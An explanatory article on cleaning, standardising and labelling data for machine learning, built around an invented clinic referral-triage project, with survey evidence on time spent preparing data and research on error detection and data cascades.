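# Data cleaning, standardisation and labelling in applied machine learning

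## The steps from raw records to a trained model

In machine learning, a program works out a rule from data instead of a programmer writing the rule by hand. The resulting rule, called a *model*, takes an input, such as an email, and returns a prediction, such as "spam". Applied machine learning applies this method to practical problems, usually with data collected for another purpose, such as billing or keeping patients' files. These data are seldom ready to learn from. Some records are wrong or duplicated, different offices write the same thing in different ways, and often nobody has written down the answers the model should learn to give. Data cleaning, standardisation and labelling fix these problems, and in many projects they take longer than the modelling.

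### The order of the work

The team first chooses what the model should predict. It then collects records and cleans them by finding wrong, missing or duplicated records and repairing, marking or removing them. Next, it standardises the remaining records so that the same thing has the same unit, code, format or name throughout. It then labels each record with the answer the model should give. The team splits the labelled records into a training set and a test set, trains the model on the first and scores it on the second. If the score is good enough, the team deploys the model, that is, uses it on new cases.

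Published lists of these steps differ in how they group the work. Amershi, Begel and colleagues (2019), in *Software Engineering for Machine Learning*, describe nine stages that teams at Microsoft commonly use: requirements, collection, cleaning, labelling, feature engineering (choosing and shaping the inputs), training, evaluation, deployment and monitoring. Their list has no separate stage for standardisation, which Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Clean Up Your Mess?*, treat as part of cleaning. *Investigating Issues that Lead to Code Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2025) starts from the same nine stages but merges cleaning, labelling and feature engineering into one phase, "data pre-processing".

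Showing the steps as a straight line is also a simplification, as Amershi and colleagues say of their own diagram. A poor score, or trouble after deployment, can send a team back to any earlier stage. For example, if the cases a model receives in use differ from those it trained on, the team may have to collect new records and repeat every step. The steps are therefore listed in the order a record passes through them, which may not be the order in which the team works.

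### An invented project, and the basic terms

The worked examples from here on all come from one invented project, and its figures are made up. A group of clinics receives referral letters, in which a doctor asks a specialist to see a patient. Some of these patients cannot wait, but staff only find that out when they reach the letter in the pile. The clinics want a model that marks each letter as urgent or not urgent on the day it arrives. They have 10,000 past letters, about 10% of them urgent, but nobody has recorded which ones. They also have a patient table, with one row per patient, that holds blood results from three laboratories.

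An *example* is one case used to train or score a model. Here, each example is one letter and the table row for the patient the letter is about.

A *feature* is an input variable that describes the example, such as the patient's age or latest haemoglobin result (haemoglobin is the protein that carries oxygen in the blood). The words of the letter also become input once software has turned them into numbers.

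A *label* is the answer attached to an example. For a letter it is either "urgent" or "not urgent".

*Annotators* assign labels, following written instructions called the *guideline*. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* reserves "annotator" for humans, but here the word also covers language models, which now do some of this work. "Annotation" also has more than one meaning. In *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) use it for labelling, judging (such as scoring an essay) and producing new data (such as video captions). The European Commission's *Article 10*, part of the EU's AI Act, lists both "annotation" and "labelling" among the data-preparation operations that developers of high-risk systems must manage, but the Act's article of definitions explains neither term.

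The clinics' files already record how many days each patient waited for an appointment, and the clinics could use this number instead of labelling the records. Google calls such a stand-in a *proxy label* and warns that proxies are often imperfect. Waiting time is an imperfect proxy because a patient may get an early appointment when the case is serious or when someone else cancels. A model trained on waiting times would learn to predict how soon patients get appointments, which only loosely matches what the clinics want.

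### Splitting, training and scoring

Once the letters have labels, the team splits them into two sets. The model learns from the *training set*, here 8,000 letters. The team then scores it on the *test set*, the other 2,000 letters, of which 200 are urgent.

The split is needed because a model can fit its training examples too closely. It may learn that letters from one particular doctor were nearly all urgent, which was true of those letters but doesn't help with letters from a doctor who isn't in the training data. Using that pattern would raise the model's score on the training letters, but mostly not on new ones.

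Most teams also hold back a third group, the *validation set*, to compare versions of the model while they are still changing it. The clinics could take 1,000 of their 8,000 training letters for this. Google's *Datasets* explains that the test set should not be used for this, because each time a team adjusts the model after looking at its test score, the model fits the quirks of the test letters a little more closely. The European Commission's *Article 3* shows a similar distinction in the AI Act, where validation data are used for tuning and testing data for an independent evaluation before the system goes on the market.

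The model contains adjustable numbers, its *weights*. It receives a letter and returns a number between 0 and 1, which one can read as its estimate of the chance that the letter is urgent. A formula, the *loss*, measures how far that number is from the label. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the label. With this formula, an output of 0.9 for a letter labelled "urgent" gives a loss of about 0.11, and an output of 0.1 gives about 2.30. The training program shifts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, moves on to other letters, and goes through the whole training set many times. It uses only the features and the labels, so if an annotator has labelled an urgent letter "not urgent", a good output of 0.9 gives a loss of about 2.30, and training pushes the model away from it.

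Some projects use an existing model instead of training their own. The clinics could give each letter to a general-purpose language model with a paragraph of instructions. They would still need letters with trustworthy labels to find out how often the model was right.

Scoring compares the model's marks with the labels in the test set. Suppose the team decides that any output above 0.5 counts as a mark of "urgent", and the 2,000 test letters come out like this:

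| | Label "urgent" | Label "not urgent" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model marks urgent | 150 | 100 | 250 |
| Model marks not urgent | 50 | 1,700 | 1,750 |
| Total | 200 | 1,800 | 2,000 |

*Accuracy* is the share of all predictions that are correct. The model got 150 + 1,700 letters right out of 2,000, or 92.5%.

*Precision* is the share of the model's positive predictions that are correct, where the positive class is what one is looking for. The model marked 250 letters urgent and 150 of them were, so its precision is 60%.

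*Recall* is the share of actual positives that the model found. The model found 150 of the 200 urgent letters, so its recall is 75%. The other 50 letters, about patients who needed to be seen quickly, stayed in the ordinary pile.

Accuracy is the least useful of the three figures, although it sounds the best. A program that marked every letter "not urgent" would be right on 1,800 of the 2,000 letters, an accuracy of 90%, but would find no urgent letters. Google gives a more extreme example, in which a model that always predicts negative reaches 99% accuracy because only 1% of cases are positive. Precision and recall are better measures for data as imbalanced as the clinics' letters.

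Precision and recall trade off against each other, though. The team, not the model, chose the cut-off of 0.5. If the team lowered it to 0.3, the model might mark 400 letters, 180 of them correctly. Recall would rise to 90%, but precision would fall to 45% and accuracy to 88%, which is lower than the accuracy of the program that never marks anything. The clinics might well still prefer this setting, because a missed letter can harm a patient, which is far worse than a nurse losing a few minutes to a false alarm. They have to decide for themselves how many false alarms to accept for each extra urgent letter the model finds. The test set is also small for measuring recall. It contains only 200 urgent letters, so each one the model gains or loses changes recall by half a percentage point.

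### Two meanings of "standardisation"

One word in the list of steps has two established meanings, which are easy to confuse because both apply to columns of numbers.

Zhou and colleagues use "standardising" to mean converting different ways of writing the same thing into one form. In their examples, "7th April 2021" becomes "20210407" and "SCHOOL" becomes "school". For the clinics, the pressing case is haemoglobin. For the same blood, laboratory A reports 135 grams per litre, laboratory B reports 13.5 grams per decilitre and laboratory C reports 8.4 millimoles per litre. Standardising these results means converting them all to one unit.

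In scikit-learn's *Preprocessing data*, part of the manual for a widely used Python library, "standardization" is arithmetic on a single column. One subtracts the column's mean from each value and divides by the column's standard deviation, a measure of how far values typically lie from the mean:

z = (x − mean) / standard deviation

Standardisation rescales a column to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If haemoglobin averages 135 grams per litre with a standard deviation of 15, a patient at 105 gets a z-score of −2. Standardising is meant to stop features with large values from dominating those with small ones, and some kinds of model train badly without it.

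"Normalisation" is also ambiguous. Google uses "Z-score normalization" for rescaling numbers by their mean and standard deviation, while Zhou and colleagues use "format normalization" for rewriting dates. *Machine Learning Pipeline for Software Engineering* (2025) combines both senses in the phrase "standardizing formats through techniques such as normalization, scaling, and encoding".

The confusion does practical harm because the calculation runs without error on a column with mixed units. A column containing only the three results above, 135, 13.5 and 8.4, has a mean of 52.3 and a standard deviation of 58.5, so the values become +1.41, −0.66 and −0.75. The column now has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, as intended, but three identical blood samples have three different values. A reader who sees in a project's notes that the team "standardised" the haemoglobin column cannot tell from that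 word whether the units matched.

From here on, *standardisation* refers only to using the same unit, code, format or name for the same thing in every record. *Feature scaling* means rescaling a numeric column.

### Where defects enter and where they show

Defects in data usually enter a project some time before anyone notices them. *Data Cascades in Machine Learning* (Sambasivan, 2021) traces them typically to the way the data are defined and collected, with effects that appear in later steps. Three defects in the clinics' project follow this pattern.

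| Defect | Where it enters | Where it first becomes visible |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong unit: the merged patient table has a haemoglobin column and no record of the unit | Collection, when the clinics join the three laboratories' files | Partly in a plot of the column, where laboratory A's values stand far apart from the rest; for B and C, often only in use, as odd errors on one laboratory's patients |
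| Duplicated patient: one person is on file at two clinics under two numbers, and the same letter is in the pile twice | Collection, when the clinics pool their records | Scoring, as a test score that looks too good |
| Unclear rule for "urgent": the guideline tells annotators to mark patients who should be seen "quickly" | Labelling, when someone writes the guideline | Labelling, if two annotators read the same letter and differ; otherwise in use, when doctors dispute the marks |

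The wrong unit is hard to spot because the ranges of plausible values overlap. A haemoglobin of 8.4 is healthy in laboratory C's millimoles per litre but clearly indicates anaemia in laboratory B's grams per decilitre.

The duplicated patient causes a problem when the data is split. If one copy of the letter goes into the training set and the other into the test set, the model is tested on a letter whose label it was trained on. This is one form of *data leakage*, in which a model is trained on information it would not have in use. Google gives the example of a spam filter that reaches 99% precision on its test emails because many of them are copies of training emails.

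The records do not show that the rule is unclear. One annotator takes "quickly" to mean within two days and another takes it to mean within two weeks, though both label carefully. Harvey and colleagues call this *ambiguity*, meaning that the instructions do not contain enough information to determine the label. If the clinics give each letter to only one annotator, no letter is labelled under both readings, so the disagreement does not show up in the finished column of labels.

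The test score is a poor check for these errors because the test letters come from the same collection as the training letters. If laboratory C's results are in the wrong unit in one set, they are in the wrong unit in the other. If the annotators read "quickly" more loosely than the doctors do, the test labels share that reading, and reproducing it raises the model's score. The first letters that the clinics have not prepared themselves arrive after deployment, without labels.

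## How much of a project goes into data, and why the work is undervalued

Writers on data science often say that data scientists spend 80% of their working week preparing data. Surveys that ask about hours give lower figures, mostly between a quarter and a half. That is still a lot of time, and practitioners say the work earns them little credit.

### Where the 80% figure comes from

Dasu and Johnson (2003), two analysts at AT&T Labs, wrote in *Exploratory Data Mining and Data Cleaning* that, in their experience, exploring and cleaning data takes 80% of the effort. In October of that year, the newsletter KDnuggets published a poll on how much of a data mining project goes into cleaning and preparation. More than half of the 187 respondents said over 60%, and Piatetsky-Shapiro (2003), in *Poll Results*, put the median at around 65–70%.

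People who quote the figure today usually rely on a later source, a 2016 survey by CrowdFlower, a company that sold data labelling and cleaning. The blogger ldodds traced one chain of references from an IBM product page to a Harvard Business Review post, then to an IBM blog, and then to CrowdFlower.

In CrowdFlower's *2016 Data Scientist report*, 60% of respondents spent more time on cleaning and organising data than on anything else, and another 19% spent the most time collecting it, which makes 79% in total. The report does not give the number of hours. An article in Forbes, which Guess quotes on the website Dataversity, reported these figures as shares of time, with 60% spent on cleaning and around 80% on preparing and managing data.

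The two readings can differ widely. Suppose three of five data scientists spend 30% of their hours on cleaning and less on every other task, while the other two spend 10% on cleaning. Then cleaning is the most time-consuming task for 60% of the group but takes only 22% of the group's hours.

CrowdFlower found that about four in five respondents named cleaning or collecting data as their biggest task. The sample was small, 80 people according to TechCentral.ie's *Data scientists bemoan status as mostly digital 'janitors'* (2016), and the company had an interest in the answer. In its report, CrowdFlower credits the "up to 80%" figure to an earlier New York Times article rather than to its own survey. According to ldodds, the article gave a range of 50 to 80%, based on interviews and expert estimates.

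The high figure is still in use. *Automated Data Readiness for Scientific AI* (Wilkinson, Anantharaj and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, states that practitioners consistently report spending 70–80% of project effort on data. Its source for the figure is a paper that proposed a scale for how ready a dataset is.

### What surveys of hours found

Anaconda (2020), which distributes Python software for data work, surveyed 2,360 people from more than 100 countries between February and April 2020. Respondents estimated that they spent 19% of their time loading data and 26% cleaning it (TechCentral.ie, *Data drudgery persists for data scientists*, 2020). They estimated that selecting, training and deploying models took about 34%. Visualising data took about 21%, according to *Data Prep Still Dominates Data Scientists’ Time, Survey Finds*.

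The total therefore depends on what counts as preparation. Cleaning alone is 26%, loading brings the total to 45%, and visualisation, which is partly a way of finding errors, brings it to 66%. Other surveys group the tasks differently. A 2018 survey by Kaggle, a site that hosts machine learning competitions, put gathering at about 11% and cleaning at 15%, according to ldodds. In Anaconda's 2022 survey, preparation and cleansing took 38%, as VentureBeat reported.

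Alteryx's *65% of Analysts Say AI Works Best When the Logic is Managed* (2026) gives the most recent figure. In its April 2026 survey, 700 data analysts said they spent an average of 5.7 hours a week preparing and cleaning data, or about 14% of a 40-hour week. Alteryx, which commissioned the survey, sells data-preparation software. Analysts and data scientists do different jobs, so the drop from Anaconda's 45% to 14% does not show a trend.

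All these numbers are people's own estimates of how they spend their working weeks. Someone who dislikes a task may well overestimate how long it takes, and 57% of CrowdFlower's respondents called cleaning and organising data the least enjoyable part of the job. Checking for this bias would require measuring the time separately, which the surveys of data work did not do. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) did this for programming, tracking developers' time on tasks and also asking them how much they believed AI had changed it.

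They also cover only the people who answered. In the clinics' project, reading 10,000 letters at two minutes each would take an annotator about 333 hours, or more than eight working weeks. None of that would appear in a survey of the data scientist's time, although the project can't do without it. So for a project with a lot of labelling, a survey of data scientists may well understate the share of work that goes into data. The surveys are better evidence for a weaker claim, that people in many kinds of organisation find preparation one of the largest parts of the job. Time spent also doesn't measure benefit, since a week of cleaning may change a model's predictions a great deal or hardly at all.

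### Why the work takes so long

Modelling code carries over from one project to the next much more easily than data does. The clinics can train their model with a free library that thousands of other teams use, but nobody else has their letters, and another hospital's labels would reflect its own definition of "urgent". Wilkinson and colleagues write that teams often rebuild similar preparation steps for each new AI application, which duplicates effort and leads to inconsistent assumptions.

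A data error that would take an hour to fix at collection can take weeks to fix once the model is trained. If the clinics notice after training that laboratory C's results are in a different unit, they have to convert the column, rescale it, train again and score again. If they notice that the guideline was unclear, they also have to relabel letters, and the annotators may have moved on to other work.

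Many repairs also depend on facts that are not in the data. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PrepBench*, measured how much this matters when a language model does the work. They took 306 data-preparation tasks from a weekly series of exercises, each with a written request and a known correct result. The best of ten models, OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex, got 54.9% right. The researchers then rewrote the requests to remove ambiguities, and accuracy rose to 85.3%. (The second figure may flatter that model slightly, because the researchers used it to check whether the rewritten requests were clear enough.)

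One of their examples is a table in which some people appear twice. The request doesn't specify whether to keep the latest record or the one with the highest fee, and a wrong guess produces a table that looks clean but contains errors. The clinics have the same problem when a patient is on file under two numbers with two haemoglobin results. A nurse may know that one sample was spoiled. Newer models outperform those tested, but a better model would still have to ask the nurse, and Xu and colleagues found that models often asked incomplete or ineffective questions. The benchmark also leaves out the hardest repairs, such as correcting an out-of-date value, which nobody can do from the table and the request alone.

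### Whether coding agents have reduced the share

Survey evidence up to early 2026 shows little change in the time spent on data preparation, despite the arrival of coding agents, which are language models that write and run programs on request. This is surprising because data preparation consists largely of writing small programs.

dbt Labs' *2025 State of Analytics Engineering Report* (2025), from a company that makes software for transforming data, found that 57% of respondents spent most of their workday maintaining or organising datasets. That was nearly the same as a year earlier, although the share using AI in their daily work had risen from 30% to 80%. In the next edition, dbt Labs' *2026 State of Analytics Engineering Report* (2026), with 363 responses from December 2025 to February 2026, it was still a majority. This question is a blunt instrument, however. A person whose time on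 datasets fell from 70% of the week to 55% would give the same answer both times.

Alteryx's *2025 State of Data Analysts in the Age of AI* surveyed 1,400 people in late 2024, who reported spending an average of six hours a week preparing and cleaning data. The April 2026 figure was 5.7 hours, but the two groups of respondents were different, so the drop could be due to chance. By 2026, 96% of the analysts used AI tools, and they spent another 3.7 hours a week checking and correcting the output. Not all of that checking is data preparation, but it probably takes up some of the time that agents save on writing code.

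Data work's share of a project can also stay high because the other work got faster. If a project has 20 hours of data work and 20 of modelling, and agents halve only the modelling time, data work rises from 50% to 67% of the total, although it still takes 20 hours.

Agents also make errors. Wilkinson and colleagues list several, such as assuming a file's conventions without checking them and computing the mean and standard deviation for feature scaling on the full dataset. The second is a form of data leakage, because it lets the test examples influence the values the model trains on. Their remedy is to have the agent call ready-made, tested preparation steps instead of writing its own code. They report that this matched specialist pipelines in climate science, protein research, materials science and nuclear fusion with less manual work. These fields have well-documented file formats, and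 it is less clear that the method would help much with referral letters.

Both vendors' surveys ended by April 2026, so they can't show the effect of the stronger agents that have come out since. The share of a project that goes into data may be falling now.

### The Data Cascades study

For *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work*, Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues (2021) interviewed people who build AI systems to find out what happens when a team gives the data too little attention, which the time surveys don't show. The title is a remark by one interviewee, who worked on healthcare in India.

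The researchers, all at Google, interviewed 53 practitioners for about 75 minutes each between May and July 2020. Twenty-three were based or mainly worked in India, 16 in the US and 14 in Nigeria, Kenya, Ghana and Uganda. All worked on what the researchers call high-stakes uses, such as cancer detection, landslide detection and wildlife protection, where a wrong prediction can harm people or other living things.

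A *data cascade* is the study's term for a series of compounding events in which a data problem causes damage in later steps. Of the 53 practitioners, 92% had experienced at least one, and 45.3% reported two or more in a given project. The researchers sorted the cascades by what triggered them, and the regional counts below are calculated from their published percentages.

| Trigger | All (53) | India (23) | East and West Africa (14) | US (16) |
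|---|---|---|---|---|
| The physical world differs from the training data, or changes | 54.7% | 13 | 6 | 10 |
| The team lacks knowledge of the field it is working in | 43.4% | 11 | 8 | 4 |
| Data collectors and developers have conflicting incentives | 32.1% | 7 | 8 | 2 |
| Organisations document their data poorly | 20.8% | 4 | 5 | 2 |

The best-known case belongs to the first row. Developers trained models for detecting eye disease on noise-free images because these gave high performance. In clinics, small specks of dust on the images made the models fail. The training images had no such specks, so the models had not learned to ignore them. As with the clinics' letters, test images from the same collection as the training images would not have revealed the problem. Cascades of this kind took the longest to appear, up to two or three years, and almost always appeared after deployment.

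A few practitioners dealt with this by deliberately adding noisy images to the training set. Cleaning can remove examples that the model needs. If some of the clinics' letters arrive as smudged faxes, deleting those from the training set makes the model worse at reading the smudged faxes that will keep arriving. A team has to repair the errors that it can also prevent or repair once the model is in use, and keep examples of the ones it can't.

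A team in India built a model to predict where poachers would strike. Patrollers disputed the predictions, and most poaching attacks turned out to be missing from the data. Following the model could have drawn patrols away from the places that needed them. Another practitioner, working with an insurer's past decisions on claims, thought that 10–15% of them were wrong. Their team could not correct the decisions, so it trained on them as they were.

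The third row is mostly about people who collect data on top of another job. Some doctors in India did not want to run a test for as long as the developers needed, and 25–30% of the recordings were too short to use. The developers had to explain why the length mattered. A community health worker told a startup founder that the job paid 3,000 rupees a month however careful the data work was, and that collecting good data had not led to a raise. In a few cases field workers made up data.

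A robotics team in the US lost four months of medical data because of poor documentation, after collaborators changed the layout of the records without understanding the context. Another team, collecting data in a Nordic ocean, kept such thorough field notes that it could later use the recorded time of a lunch break to save a large part of the dataset.

The 92% is a share of interviewees, not of projects. The researchers found participants partly through personal contacts and referrals, and they defined a cascade so broadly that most people with four or five years in the field would probably have experienced one. The regional differences rest on very few people, with only two practitioners behind each of the last two rows in the US column. The researchers produced the percentages by sorting interview transcripts into categories, which is itself a kind of annotation, and did not measure how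 far they agreed with one another. The pandemic also prevented them from visiting the projects. The study is good evidence of how data problems develop and what practitioners think caused them, but much weaker evidence of how common those problems are, especially outside high-stakes fields or after 2020.

### Why the work earns little credit

Most of Sambasivan and colleagues' interviewees knew that data quality mattered, but they described incentives that pushed them towards working on models anyway. Papers on new models bring citations, which help people get jobs and research placements. Improvements to a dataset are hard to track, so managers seldom reward them.

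Training also gave data work little attention. Courses used small, clean example datasets, and a practitioner in West Africa said they rarely taught cleaning. Yet 74% of those interviewed had to collect data from scratch for their projects, and many admitted they were unprepared for it.

Money was short as well, particularly in India and in East and West Africa. Clients and funders expected "magic" from AI and were reluctant to pay for good data collection and annotation. Some developers responded by pushing up the model's score for a client demonstration, which made it even harder to argue for spending on the data.

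Some companies in the industry also describe data preparation as lesser work. Anaconda commented on its 2020 survey that preparation "takes valuable time away from real data science work", which implies that preparation is not part of that work, and CrowdFlower called it janitorial.

### Whether "neglected" is the right word

There is a fair case that data work is not neglected, since people spend a lot of time on it and businesses pay for it. In 2016 CrowdFlower's whole business was selling labelled and cleaned data, and developers of large language models now pay outside firms to write and grade training examples. In dbt Labs' 2025 survey, 38% of respondents planned to spend more on data quality tools, second only to the 45% who planned to spend more on AI tools. ldodds objects to the complaint itself, arguing that data scientists should be working with data and that some friction is useful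 if it makes them understand the data.

Those points show that organisations spend on data, but not that they credit the people who do the work. A company can buy labels from a supplier and still promote only the engineers who build models. Buying labels may even fit the attitude that Sambasivan and colleagues describe, in which developers treat data collection as a non-technical task to hand to someone else. A large AI company's budget also does not help a small project. The clinics would still have to persuade someone to pay for 333 hours of reading letters before they had a model to show.

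Checking data still seems to come second where money is available. In dbt Labs' 2026 survey, 72% of respondents prioritised AI-assisted coding, while 24% prioritised AI-assisted pipeline management, which includes testing and quality controls. The respondents reported poor data quality more often than any other obstacle.

"Undervalued" therefore fits the evidence better than "neglected". Sambasivan proposes giving data work the same kinds of rewards that model builders already receive, by rewarding employees who collect, label and maintain data and by making room for data research at conferences. She also calls for standard measures of how well a dataset represents the thing it describes. Model builders have long had accuracy, precision and recall, but a person who spends a month repairing a patient table usually has no comparable number to report.

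## Finding and repairing errors in a table, and what the repairs gain

Teams usually clean a table in a set order. They profile each column, write rules that valid records must satisfy, look for duplicates, examine outliers, deal with missing values, and log what they change. When a value looks wrong, they can repair it, mark it as missing, drop the record or leave it alone. They must choose carefully, because a bad repair is often harder to spot than the original error.

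### Profiling the columns

A profile is a short summary of each column, such as the share of missing values, the lowest and highest value, and the most common one. Any data library can produce it in a few lines of code. In the clinics' invented project, the profile of laboratory A's 3,000 patients might include these columns:

| Column | Missing | Lowest | Highest | Most common |
|---|---|---|---|---|
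| Date of birth | 0% | 1 January 1900 | 3 May 2062 | 1 January 1900 (88 rows) |
| Haemoglobin, grams per litre | 14% | 52 | 999 | 999 (30 rows) |
| Weight, kilograms | 31% | 2.9 | 712 | 70 (290 rows) |

A birth year of 2062 appears because a program read the two-digit year 62 as 2062, and subtracting 100 years repairs it. The 88 people listed as born on 1 January 1900 are probably patients whose date of birth a clerk didn't know, on a form that required one. Someone calls the laboratory and learns that 999 means a spoiled sample. The team should mark both the 1900 date and the 999s as missing. Leaving the 999s in those 30 rows would raise the column's mean by about 10 grams per litre.

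The weights are harder to repair. The 712 is probably 71.2 with a lost decimal point, but the team can't be sure, so it looks for a second weight in the patient's file and marks the value as missing if there isn't one. The value 70 is far more common than 69 or 71, perhaps because staff type it when they have no scales to hand. Nobody can tell any guesses from the real 70s, so the team leaves them all unchanged.

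### Rules that valid records must satisfy

A rule is a condition that a program can test on every record. Some rules allow no exceptions. For example, a letter about a patient cannot be dated before the patient's birth. Other rules hold for nearly everyone. Haematocrit, the percentage of blood volume taken up by red cells, is usually about three times the haemoglobin in grams per decilitre. A record with haemoglobin 8.4 and haematocrit 41 is suspicious, although each number is plausible by itself. A program can mark a value that breaks a strict rule as missing without review, but a person should check one that breaks a looser rule, because conditions such as iron deficiency also shift the ratio.

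In *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value*, Manoj, Aiyer and colleagues (2026) tested rule-based checks on real data. Their program used a language model to read published papers and extract measurements of how crystals change the path of light under a voltage. The checks rejected 402 of the 816 extracted values, some only because they fell outside the database's scope. The researchers then compared 112 of the values that passed against a reference compiled by hand and found 30 defective. One rule checked whether a crystal's symmetry permits a given measurement, but it covered only one class of crystal. Extending it to every class and adding a few other simple checks caught 21 of the 30. The 112 values came from three dense older papers, so the defect rate elsewhere is probably lower.

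Seven of the nine remaining errors were correct numbers recorded under a wrong but permitted name. The equivalent in the clinics' data is a normal blood result entered for the wrong patient. It breaks no rule, so someone can find it only by checking the laboratory's own file.

### Duplicates

If someone scanned the same letter twice, the team drops one copy so that the letter doesn't count double in training. If one patient is on file under two numbers, the team merges the two rows after checking that they belong to the same person, since a father and son can share a name and an address. Merging two people's rows by mistake is worse than leaving a duplicate, because it mixes their blood results. The team should keep two letters written a month apart about the same patient, because both are genuine.

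Identical rows are not proof of an error. The public table of 32,581 loans used in Maurino (2025), *How Data Quality Affects Machine Learning Models for Credit Risk Assessment*, contains 165 duplicated rows. The table has no customer number, so some of these rows may describe different people with the same age, income and loan.

Copies can also enter a table when a source quotes earlier results. Manoj and colleagues' checks blocked 86 values that would have entered the database as a paper's own measurements, when the paper had only cited them or listed them for comparison. A program that reads blood results from referral letters would make the same mistake if it recorded last month's test, quoted by the doctor, as a new one.

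### Outliers

An outlier is a value far from the others. The z-score from feature scaling fails to find outliers in small groups. Suppose laboratory A has tested one patient five times and recorded 134, 137, 135, 13.6 and 136. The mean is 111 and the standard deviation 49, so the wrong value gets a z-score of only −2.0, because it pulls the mean towards itself and inflates the standard deviation. With five values, no z-score computed this way can be further from zero than 2.

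Manoj and colleagues use the median instead, together with the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance of the values from their median:

robust z = 0.6745 × (x − median) / MAD

The constant makes the result comparable to an ordinary z-score. Here the median is 135 and the distances from it are 1, 2, 0, 121.4 and 1, so the MAD is 1. The wrong value scores −82, far outside the cut-off of 3.5. Manoj and colleagues also set a minimum for the MAD, because otherwise ordinary variation looks extreme in a group of nearly identical values. They calculate on a logarithmic scale, where a lost decimal point always shifts a value by exactly 1. A value that differs from its group by almost exactly a factor of ten, like 13.6, is a good candidate for repair.

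An outlier may also be real. Laboratory A's lowest haemoglobin value, 52, would mean dangerous anaemia. If it is correct, the patient is one the clinics are trying to find, and a script that deletes extreme values would remove the examples most useful for training the model.

When a table has no repeated measurements, one can train a model on part of it, predict the rest, and list the records where the prediction is furthest off. This method cannot separate errors from genuine exceptions either. When Manoj and colleagues ran it on 232 records from their crystal database, it flagged 20, and about half were legitimate. They use it only to decide which records a person should check first. In a simulation where 15% of records were wrong, checking the most suspicious 15% found 83% of the errors.

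### Missing values

How to treat a gap depends on why the value is missing. Statisticians distinguish three cases, and their names for them are confusing.

Values are *missing completely at random* when the gaps have nothing to do with the patients. For example, if a courier drops a box of samples and 60 results are lost, the remaining patients are still representative, so deleting the 60 rows makes the training set smaller without biasing it.

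Despite the name, values are *missing at random* when the gaps depend on something the table records. Suppose doctors order blood tests for 400 of 1,000 young patients and 900 of 1,000 old ones, and the results average 145 for the young and 125 for the old. The mean of all the results is 131, because older patients supplied most of them. If untested patients resemble tested ones of the same age, the true mean for all 2,000 patients is 135. Filling each gap with the average for the patient's age group gives a mean of 135, whereas filling every gap with 131 gives 131.

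Values are *missing not at random* when the gaps depend on the missing value itself. For example, if the most severely anaemic patients go straight to a hospital whose results never reach the clinics, the lowest values will be missing, and filling the gaps with any average makes the sickest patients look normal. The clinics cannot detect this from the table alone, because the evidence is in the missing results, so they would have to ask the hospital. They can at least add a column that records whether the result was missing, so that the model can learn that patients without a result are more often urgent.

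Dropping rows has another drawback, as it did with the smudged faxes, because letters about patients without a blood test will keep arriving after deployment. Some models accept missing values directly, so the gaps need no repair. These include several common decision-tree programs and TabPFN v2, a model for tables that adds its own marker for each missing value.

### Logging the changes

For every change, the log should record the row, the column, the old and new values, the reason, and who or what made the decision. The original file stays unchanged. Manoj and colleagues store each repaired value beside the original because some repairs are wrong. In their simulation, moving the decimal point restored 92% of the values flagged for that repair, and the other 8% were different errors that happened to be off by about a factor of ten. The log lets a team reverse such repairs when they turn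 out to be wrong. It also lists the changes the clinics' software must make to new records. For example, if the team changed 999 to "missing" before training, the deployed system must do the same.

### Why the split comes before some repairs

Repairs that use only the record itself, such as changing 2062 to 1962, can safely run on the whole table. Other repairs use numbers calculated from many records, such as the average used to fill a gap or the cut-off for an outlier. For these, the team has to split the data first, calculate the numbers from the training set, and apply them unchanged to the test set. Otherwise the repair causes data leakage, as feature scaling on the full dataset does.

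The effect is tiny for a plain average over thousands of rows, but serious when the repair uses the label. If a missing haemoglobin value in an urgent letter is filled with the average for urgent patients, the features then contain information about the label, which is not available when a new letter arrives. Choosing among cleaning methods by their test scores also leaks information from the test set. Berti-Equille (2026), in *Model-Aware Data Cleaning for Tabular Foundation Models*, sets aside 20% of each dataset as the test set, compares methods on a quarter of the remainder, refits the chosen method on all of the remainder, and then scores it once on the test set.

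The search for duplicates has to cover the whole table before the split, because the split depends on the results. Suppose the clinics assign letters to the training and test sets at random, and 60 of the 200 urgent test letters concern patients who also have letters in the training set. The model may have learned to associate a certain name or rare diagnosis with "urgent". If it finds 58 of those 60 letters but only 92 of the other 140, recall is 150 of 200, or 75%, but only 66% for patients with no letters in the training set.

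Assigning all of a patient's letters to either the training set or the test set fixes this. But the clinics will also use the model on returning patients, so part of its advantage on them is genuine. Splitting by date, with older letters for training and newer ones for testing, comes closer to what the clinics will experience. Reporting recall separately for new and returning patients shows how well the model does on each group.

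### What cleaning gains in experiments

To measure the gain from repairing errors, Manoj and colleagues built a dataset in which they knew every error. It had 400 invented materials, each with six features and a property to predict, and about 1,300 reports of that property. They corrupted a chosen share of the reports in ways they had seen in real papers, such as misreading digits and attaching values to the wrong material. They then trained a decision-tree model and compared its predictions for other materials with the true values. They repeated this on ten random versions of the data.

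| Training data and method | Average error (powers of ten) |
|---|---|
| No errors, no cleaning | 0.132 |
| No errors, cleaned anyway | 0.139 |
| 15% bad records, no cleaning | 0.175 |
| 15% bad records, median of each material's reports | 0.171 |
| 15% bad records, training method less sensitive to extreme values | 0.153 |
| 15% bad records, suspicious records given less weight | 0.140 |
| 15% bad records, all checks combined | 0.136 |

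Without cleaning, 15% bad records raised the error by 32%, so a typical prediction was off by a factor of about 1.50 instead of 1.36. Using rules, agreement between reports and the model-based check together, and repairing lost decimal points, removed nearly all of this increase. Taking the median of each material's reports helped little because just over half of the materials had only one report. On error-free data, the model-based check still flagged 4.5% of the records, and removing them made the model slightly worse.

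A few bad records do so much damage because a squared loss gives large errors a large influence. A value wrong by a factor of 1,000 adds as much to the loss as about 5,000 correct records. Errors are also concentrated among the largest and smallest values. With 15% bad records, 89% of the twenty largest values were errors, compared with 1% after cleaning. Similarly, if the clinics sorted their table by haemoglobin to call the most anaemic patients first, a few results in the wrong unit would fill the top of the list.

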